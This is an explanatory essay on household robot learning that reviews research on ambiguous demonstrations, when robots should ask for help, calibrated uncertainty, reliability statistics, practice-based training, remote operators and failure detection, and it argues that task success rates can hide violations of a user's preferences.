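When a person's demonstrations vary in some feature, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about that feature or wasn't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who carries a coffee cup past a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not mind how close the cup comes, or she may have been too busy keeping it upright. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats the variation as a sign that the distance matters little, so the robot may later carry the cup uncomfortably close to the laptop.

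Merker and colleagues replace the single $\beta$ of the noisily rational model with a separate level of attention for each feature:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it and $\beta_i$ is how reliably she attended to it while demonstrating. The model depends only on the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$. Someone who cares a lot but paid no attention ($\theta_i = 5$, $\beta_i = 0$) and someone who paid attention but doesn't care ($\theta_i = 0$, $\beta_i = 5$) are equally likely to produce any given set of demonstrations, so the robot has to ask.

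Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying uses the variance across a person's demonstrations to decide what to ask about. If three paths pass 38, 40 and 42 centimetres from the laptop, the variance is 4. If they pass at 15, 40 and 65 centimetres, it is 625. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate many demonstrators who either pursue or ignore each feature and record the typical variance in both cases. The robot then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variances it has observed. Before that, a language model removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork, so that the robot doesn't ask about every irrelevant object on the table.

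The robot then says what it is unsure of, for example "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it assumes the person paid high attention to the named feature in the new demonstrations and low attention to it in the original ones. For the other features, it assumes the reverse. In simulation, this usually recovered the person's preferences with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random.

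Low variance can mislead the robot too. If the laptop stood at the far edge of the table in every demonstration, all the paths would stay well away from it, and the robot might conclude that the person had kept her distance on purpose. Merker and colleagues mention this kind of limited coverage as a cause of ambiguity, but the robot probably could not detect it from variance alone.

They also tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations in three conditions: after a plain request, after watching the robot perform the task with what it had learned so far, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. Only the demonstrations after an explanation improved the learned reward on average. The change was +0.021, or about 2% of the range of true rewards among the test paths, compared with −0.018 after a plain request and −0.016 after watching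 the robot.

The gain also depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it treated all demonstrations alike, those given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The explanation is still useful because it gives the robot a reason to assume that the person attended to the named feature. After watching the robot, people often misidentified the feature it had neglected.

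However, the study did not test whether the robot can tell if a person doesn't care about a feature or just wasn't paying attention to it. The researchers told participants beforehand that all four objectives mattered: keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, and avoiding electronics and people. Nobody therefore had a reason to be indifferent, and the explanation always named the right feature. Some participants also misread the request about the laptop and demonstrated a safe working distance, going closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. Asking first whether the distance matters might work better, and Merker and colleagues suggest this as a next step. It could also save time, since answering "no" takes a second and each demonstration took about 16 seconds.

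### A guarantee on how often the robot is right

If a language model's stated confidence is unreliable, the robot can compare it with examples where the right answer is known. KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*, does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any confidence score into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. It works in four steps:

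1. The developers collect examples of instructions with the correct next action. For each, they record $\kappa = 1 - f$, where $f$ is the language model's confidence in the correct action.
2. They sort these scores and find a cut-off $\hat q$ that is high enough to cover the desired share of examples.
3. In a new situation, the language model proposes several actions, and the robot keeps all those with a confidence of at least $1 - \hat q$.
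4. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the basic method uses the 341st smallest score as its cutoff. Suppose that score is 0.7, so the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.3. Someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, so the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that action 0.9, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

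The guarantee is

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $y$ is the correct action, $C(x)$ is the set the robot keeps in situation $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate the user will accept. It holds however poor the language model is, but a poor model leads to more questions. On a set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, a model with a bias towards certain answer letters.

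The robot completes the task at the promised rate only if the person also answers correctly and the robot recognises the objects and carries out the chosen action. On a real robot in the kitchen, the chosen plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it completed 51%.

The guarantee holds on average across situations and weights every mistake equally. A robot with an 85% guarantee could be right about every paper cup and wrong about every ring, as long as rings are rare. KnowNo controls how often the robot is wrong, while the ask-or-act rule also accounts for how serious each mistake is. A robot could combine them by setting a smaller $\epsilon$ for valuable objects and irreversible actions, with separate calibration examples for those cases.

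### When the setting changes

Conformal prediction assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and ordinary changes are enough to break that assumption. If the owner's sister gives vaguer instructions or keeps more bowls on the counter, the old cut-off may let the robot act when it should ask. *INSIGHT* (2025), which predicts when a vision-language-action model needs help, counts new object positions and unfamiliar objects as distribution shifts. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot. A software update could also break the assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the settings a language model runs with can make conformal prediction's guarantee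 unreliable even if the tasks stay the same.

The error can be large. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a system calibrated on one set of arithmetic problems had a 14.8% error rate on another, against a target of 5%. That test involved written reasoning rather than robots, but the cause is the same.

Collecting new examples would restore the guarantee, but labelling 400 of them took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Few owners would do that each time they rearranged the kitchen. One alternative is to adjust the error setting after every decision:

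$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \gamma\,(\epsilon - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the robot's set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ scales the adjustment. With a target error of 10% and $\gamma = 0.02$, each miss lowers the setting by 0.018, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. Each success raises it by 0.002. These changes cancel out at one miss for every nine successes. *Green SARC* (2026) applied this method to language-model workloads. After a shift, a fixed cut-off covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, which made the system needlessly cautious. The adjustments brought coverage back to 90.0%.

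In a home, the robot often wouldn't know $e_t$. If it acts without asking and the owner says nothing, it may have been right, or she may not have noticed the mistake, so the guarantee would depend on how closely she watches.

Other methods try to predict the effect of a change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a measurable property of the surroundings, such as traffic density, to generate artificial calibration data for present conditions, and adds a margin for errors in that data. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) carries a calibration over to a new sensor or data format. Neither clearly suits a household whose habits change in ways no sensor measures. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a successor to KnowNo for longer plans, still assumes that the data in calibration and in use come from the same distribution.

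### Leaving things alone and offering a guess

Leaving the ring on the table was better than throwing it away or asking. APOLLO, the system in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, treats "leave it unplaced" as one of the possible places for an object. A small model, trained on one user's past arrangements, gives each place a probability. If the two highest probabilities are too close, APOLLO passes the decision to a language model. The results table gives average accuracy per scene on a new set of simulated rooms.

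| Method | Objects that belonged somewhere | Objects to leave unplaced | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| Small personal model alone | 17% | 56% | 38% |
| APOLLO | 25% | 47% | 39% |

The language model was better at placing objects, while the personal model was better at leaving them alone. Combining the two hardly improved on the personal model overall, even though APOLLO sent 57% of the objects to the language model. A language model generated the rooms and the users' habits, so the results don't show how well APOLLO would suit real people.

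APOLLO never asks the user, although a language model's common sense predicts personal habits poorly. When the robot is unsure about such a habit and a mistake would be serious, it needs to ask.

PARAssist, the system by Aliasghari and Nejat that learns which tasks a person tends to hand over, responds to vague requests by offering to do a specific task. When the user says "help me with the laundry", a vision-language model lists up to ten tasks and scores each from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the situation. The robot multiplies each score by the estimated probability that the user would want help with that kind of task. For example, if starting the washer scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for preference, and picking up a sock scores 0.7 and 0.8, the products are 0.27 and 0.56. The robot therefore offers to pick up the sock, and the user only has to say yes or no.

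Aliasghari and Nejat tested this in three scenarios with a user who had previously asked for help with reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions both fitted that pattern and helped start the laundry. Without the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 of 10 trials for reaching and 6 of 10 for lifting. However, the robot took about a minute to produce its suggestions, and many people would have picked up the sock themselves in that time. Reducing the model's reasoning cut the delay to between 20 and 24 seconds, but also cut the number of successful trials from 29 to 25. They have not yet tested whether users find the suggestions helpful.

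### Do people tire of questions?

One objection is that people will soon tire of a robot that keeps asking. KnowNo's help rate of 67% in the kitchen would probably be unbearable at home. But teaching a robot that asks no questions is also work, because the person has to guess what it hasn't learned.

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of effort in *EgoAsk*. Their system uses smart glasses to share the user's view with a household robot, so the robot can learn facts such as who owns a mug and what they drink from it. The system looks for missing facts that would affect how the robot helps later, and scores each from 0 to 2 on both usefulness and relevance to what the user is doing. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest result, unless every result is zero.

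Eighteen people tidied household objects in three rounds. In one, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and in the third it asked while they worked. The robot could ask up to three questions about each of five objects. The table gives average burden ratings from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| Burden | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
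|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling what they did with an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Questions did not noticeably change the overall workload, but they meant people did not have to work out what to teach. When the questions came during the task, people also did not have to remember what they had done. These questions seemed to interrupt people more, but the evidence is weak because the overall difference between the three rounds was not statistically significant. Eleven of the 18 people liked questions during the task best, five preferred questions afterwards and two preferred to decide for themselves. Several were annoyed when a question came after they had moved on to another object.

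Merker and colleagues also found no significant difference in workload between their three conditions. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred the plain request. These results suggest that people accept a limited number of well-chosen questions. Each study took place in a single session, so the results don't show how people would feel after a month. Hu and colleagues also did not check whether what the robot learned was accurate.

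A question is also more disruptive if the robot has just asked another one. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* applies an interruption penalty that is high just after each question and falls with time, which keeps the robot from asking many questions in quick succession. The robot can also save up questions that aren't urgent. It has to ask about a ring before it empties the bin, but it can ask about paper cups when the owner next sits down.

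Storing the answer can also make a minor question worth asking. Asking about one paper cup costs 50 cents to avoid an expected loss of 20 cents, but asking "Should I clear away half-full cups?" covers every later cup as well. If the robot would otherwise make the same guess three times, the expected loss is 60 cents, which is more than the cost of asking. EgoAsk stores the answers it receives for this reason, and it doesn't ask again about facts it already has. One participant wanted more than "Okay, I've remembered it" from the robot, because that reply didn't tell them what it had stored. If the robot repeats the rule back, the owner can correct a misunderstanding before the robot applies it to every cup.

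## Reliability: what a success rate means for the person served

Asking questions and storing the answers reduces the arm's wrong guesses, but eventually the owner wants to leave the room while it works. Whether she can depends on its reliability: how often it completes the task, how often it does so the way she wants, how often it causes harm, and whether it stops or hands over to a person when it can't continue.

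### Success, interventions and severity

A success rate covers only the first of these. In the invented figures below, each of two arms has carried 1,000 cups.

| Outcome | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered by the route she wanted | 700 | 930 |
| Delivered by a route she disliked | 290 | 20 |
| Stopped and asked for help | 0 | 48 |
| Spilled the coffee | 10 | 2 |

Arm A has the higher success rate, 99% against 95%. But suppose a disliked route costs the owner the equivalent of 10 cents, a request for help 50 cents and a spill $20. Arm A's mistakes would then cost her $229, while Arm B's mistakes and requests would cost her $66.

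The burden of interventions also depends on how many tasks the robot does. A robot that needs help with 4.8% of its tasks will need it about once a day in a home with 20 chores a day, but nearly three times an hour in a café that serves 60 cups an hour. If a company counts tasks rescued by a remote worker as successes, the success rate means little without the number of rescues.

### What a run of successes shows

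Suppose the arm delivers 20 cups out of 20. If its true failure rate is $f$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a robot succeeds in all 20 test attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 13.9%, so it could still fail about one time in seven. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, the limit is 5.8%. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a failure, or about 15 days at 20 chores a day.

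Even a 1% failure rate is noticeable in daily use. A robot that does 20 chores a day would fail about once every five days, and only 24% of weeks would pass without a failure.

These calculations assume that every attempt is equally likely to fail. If most failures happen on dark worktops, a robot that averages 99% across many homes could fail every day in a home that has one. A software update also weakens the evidence from earlier attempts, because the robot made them with a different policy.

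### How to compare robots fairly

Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, tested whether pretraining on many tasks makes a policy better. They compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then fine-tuned with policies trained from scratch on one task. They took several precautions:

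- The testers did not know which policy was controlling the robot.
- For each starting arrangement of objects, the robot ran every policy in random order. Before each attempt, the tester matched the scene to a picture overlaid on the camera view.
- Each policy made 50 attempts per task and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation.
- Testers answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, so the results distinguished a near miss from a robot that did nothing.
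- Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts.
- The team adjusted its significance tests for the number of policies compared.

The pretrained and fine-tuned policies did better overall, and the difference was clearer when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, they were significantly better on three under ordinary conditions and on ten under distribution shift.

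The fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of its 200 attempts to turn a cup upside down. In 89 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting pose. A success rate counts standing still the same as breaking the cup, though standing still is merely a nuisance.

Even this study could not have shown that a robot was reliable enough for home use. The team chose hard tasks, aiming for success rates around 50%, to measure differences between policies. A policy that succeeds in 25 of 50 attempts has a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 63%. Rechecking also gave a different result from the recorded success in 2.31% of cases, more than twice the failure rate of a robot that succeeds 99% of the time. Measuring such a robot's reliability would therefore require more accurate judging as well as more attempts.

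### Practice after imitation

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that imitation can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but rarely one that succeeds every time, because small errors compound. The company's remedy, Recap, adds coaching and practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how it works:

1. The developers pretrain a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They also train a value function, a second network that estimates how many steps remain until the robot completes the task.
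2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task.
3. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
4. The developers retrain the value function on all the attempts and use it to label each action as good or bad. The policy then trains on both kinds, with the label as an extra input. Expert corrections always count as good.
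5. In use, the policy always receives the "good" label. The developers can repeat steps 3 and 4.

The labels depend on each action's advantage:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

The reward $r$ is −1 for each step, with a large penalty if the attempt ends in failure, and $V$ is the value function's estimate of the total reward still to come. Suppose the robot is 60 steps from finishing, so $V$ is −60. If it is 45 steps away ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5. If it is 55 steps away, the advantage is −5. With a threshold of zero, those ten steps count as good in the first case and bad in the second.

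A good value function helps the robot learn from mistakes whose effects appear later. If the robot grips an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle, it may not fail until it tries to insert the holder. The value function gives a lower estimate as soon as the grip goes wrong, so the grip gets the bad label.

Recap more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every main task except the varied laundry, where the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. These gains took a lot of practice. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with expert corrections. People also had to reset the scenes and judge the results.

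The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home without interruption. But an uninterrupted run can still contain failures. At a 90% success rate, the chance of 50 correct folds in a row is about 0.5%.

In one test that came close to teaching a preference, the researchers counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. They started each attempt from a position from which the earlier policy often folded the shirt wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections from people, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can therefore make a robot follow a preference reliably if the people judging its attempts count that preference as part of success. But few owners would label 1,200 attempts to get their shirts folded a certain way.

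### Learning corrections from human video

Recap relies partly on experts to show what the robot should have done after a mistake. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace those experts with models pretrained on about one million samples of human video. One model predicts how a scene will change after an action, and another estimates how close the result is to success. The researchers adapt both models to the robot using about 400 autonomous attempts.

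After 25 demonstrations of a task, the robot attempts it 20 times. For moments in the failed attempts, the system then looks for a better action:

1. It finds a similar moment in a successful attempt.
2. It generates several possible actions, steering them towards what the policy would do at that successful moment while still taking account of the present scene.
3. It predicts the outcome of each and selects the one with the highest estimated value.
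4. The selected action replaces the original one in the training data.

Two rounds of this raised average success on seven real tasks from 40% to 81%. People reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes but provided no corrections. On the five tasks with a mobile robot, success rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two. Each of these three rates comes from 75 attempts, so the 85.3% has a 95% interval of about 76% to 92%.

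The researchers also tested the corrections directly by restoring 30 failed situations and having the robot carry out one correction before its original policy took over again. The robot recovered in 19 cases with the system's top-ranked correction, in 10 with the middle-ranked one and in one with the lowest-ranked.

Recap without expert corrections reached 61.3% on the same five tasks, but with only 20 attempts per round, whereas Amin, Aniceto and colleagues used hundreds. The comparison therefore shows an advantage when practice is scarce, but it doesn't show that the method would do better at Recap's usual scale. An 85% success rate is also too low for a home, where a robot doing 20 chores a day would fail at three of them on average.

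### Robots at work, with people on call

Companies can offer a useful service before their robots are that reliable if people help remotely. Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (February 2026) includes accounts by two customers that use π0.6, without Recap's practice stage. One of them, Weave, has robots that fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. When the developers added Weave's data to pretraining, repeated missed grasps per load fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. Weave's remote specialists still step in to make some folds presentable.

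Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could be a single long breakdown or about 200 five-second corrections. A warehouse with a remote team can handle either, but in a home, that many corrections would mean someone looking through the robot's cameras about 25 times an hour. The companies chose which results to publish, so their typical shifts may be worse.

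Home-robot makers also use remote operators. 1X's *NEO* page describes a humanoid that works autonomously by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which also provides training data. 1X (2026) announced in April that its factory had begun full-scale production and that it planned the first customer deliveries for that year. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner must approve the operator's access by voice or phone and can mark rooms the robot may not enter. In an early press trial, a person controlled NEO, but folding one garment still took two minutes and the robot almost fell while closing a dishwasher. This suggests that some failures come from the hardware or the controls and persist even with a human operator.

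Weave makes a different promise for its home robot, Isaac 1. Reece (2026) quotes the company as saying the robot does its two main routines autonomously, with teleoperation "when needed to guarantee we complete tasks". A remote operator who steps in on demand can rescue a chore that goes wrong halfway through, whereas a scheduled session mainly covers chores the owner already knows the robot can't do. Reece objects that a home robot isn't ready until it can work without outside help and keep the home private. New Atlas similarly complained that much of the marketing for Weave's earlier Isaac 0 would suit a fully autonomous robot equally well.

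A remote operator makes the coffee more likely to arrive. But unless the operator's screen shows the owner's preferences, the operator has no more information than the robot about how far from the laptop to place the cup.

### Detecting a failure in time

On-demand help requires the robot, or someone watching it, to notice that something has gone wrong. A value function could help detect this. In examples from Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, the function's estimate drops when the robot makes a mistake, so the robot could stop after a large drop. They do not report how many failures this rule would catch.

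Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a related check on recordings of 37 failed attempts. For each moment after the first error, their system looked for a successful attempt with a similar image and similar progress. If it found none, it rejected the correction. A working robot could instead stop and call for help when it finds no match. The table shows how often this would have happened.

| State after the first error | Failed attempts | Moments rejected |
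|---|---|---|
| Slightly off course | 14 | 32% |
| Further off course | 15 | 62% |
| Task no longer possible | 8 | 77% |

The check responded more often to more serious failures, but it accepted 23% of the moments when the task could no longer be completed. It also rejected about a third of the moments when the gripper was typically less than three centimetres off course. These results come from recordings of failures, so they don't show how quickly the check would stop a robot in operation or how often it would interrupt a successful attempt.

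False alarms matter because a good robot rarely fails. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly stops 5% of chores that would have succeeded. With 20 chores a day and a 1% failure rate, it misses only one failure every 50 days. But it raises about one false alarm a day, which is more than five for every real failure it catches. The owner may start to dismiss the alarms without looking.

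A detector trained on task success will also miss most preference errors. For example, an arm that carries the cup straight over the laptop, against the user's preference, is still making good progress towards the far side of the table.

### Why task success is not enough

A higher success rate does not by itself make a robot reliable for its user. Demonstrations usually fit more than one preference, and everyday use brings situations in which those preferences call for different actions. A capable robot that has inferred the wrong preference will then act on it, and the result will still be scored as a success.

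The claim about demonstrations is the best supported because it follows from the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning, and because copying the demonstrated actions doesn't avoid the problem.

A new situation exposes the ambiguity only if the possible preferences call for different actions there, as they do when a full cup is near a paper notebook but not when the table is empty. Nobody has measured how often this happens in real homes. In LIBERO-PeRM, preference satisfaction fell in new layouts mostly because the models failed the tasks, so for current models, task failure may often be a larger problem than ambiguous preferences.

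As robots become more competent, they can also complete more tasks in a way the user didn't want. Let $s$ be the task success rate and $q$ the share of successful attempts that respect the user's preference. The robot completes the task the way she wanted in a share $sq$ of attempts and the wrong way in a share $s(1-q)$. If $q$ stays at 60% while $s$ rises from 80% to 99%, the first share rises from 48% to 59% and the second from 32% to 40%. The robot is more useful overall, but it carries the cup over the laptop more often.

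Practice could even lower $q$. Recap's reward subtracts a point for every step, so if the detour around the laptop takes 70 steps and the direct path over it takes 50, the direct path scores 20 points more. Practice will favour the direct path unless the people who label the attempts count it as a failure. In the collar test, by contrast, the success criterion required the robot to fold the shirt correctly, and it learned to do so.

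There is direct evidence, at least in simulation, that task scores can hide preference errors. Before preference training, π0.5 completed nearly all of LIBERO-PeRM's motion tasks but mostly failed to follow the preferences. Helix 2.5's towel test did not score household preferences.

Better task performance still matters, since a robot that drops the cup satisfies nobody. Training can also improve both task performance and preference satisfaction, as fine-tuning did in LIBERO-PeRM's familiar layouts. But someone has to measure and train for preference satisfaction separately.

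### Common sense, corrections and low stakes

Language models can remove much of the ambiguity about widely shared preferences without any demonstration. They would keep coffee away from a laptop, for example. They help less with personal habits, as TidyBot's scenarios showed, though the gap is probably smaller in an ordinary home, since those scenarios were built around such habits. Identifying the preference is also not enough if the policy can't act on it, as when the untrained π0.5 did not follow preferences stated in its instructions.

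Users can also correct mistakes as they happen. This works well when the person is present and the mistake is easy to see, and in the tomato-moving study a little guidance was enough to satisfy most people. But Amin, Aniceto and colleagues found that even expert operators could not intervene well every time or improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Some mistakes also cannot be corrected, as in the eight recorded failures where the task was no longer possible.

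Correction takes longer once the owner stops watching. If she notices one violation in four and corrects it at once, the robot will break her rule four times on average before it learns. That is tolerable if the robot is putting mugs on the wrong shelf, but not if it is spilling coffee on a keyboard.

The most persuasive objection is that most chores have low stakes. A towel folded in thirds instead of halves does little harm, and companies can keep robots away from more dangerous work. 1X's chief executive says that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. That restriction would rule out the fresh coffee. Such limits make failures less severe, even if the robot misunderstands its user just as often.

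Rare mistakes can account for most of the cost. Suppose a robot does 20 chores a day and gets a preference wrong in 5% of them, or about one a day. If each mistake costs the owner 10 cents in annoyance, the total is about $37 a year. If one mistake in 2,000 also ruins a $1,500 laptop, that adds an expected $274 a year, even though such an accident would happen less than once every five years on average. A test of 50 attempts would almost certainly not include one.

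A fixed rule against carrying open drinks over electronics would prevent most of that loss while adding a few seconds to each trip. Developers can write such rules for hazards that most homes share, but not for a watercolour drying beside a broken laptop, so the owner has to tell the robot about it or the robot has to ask.
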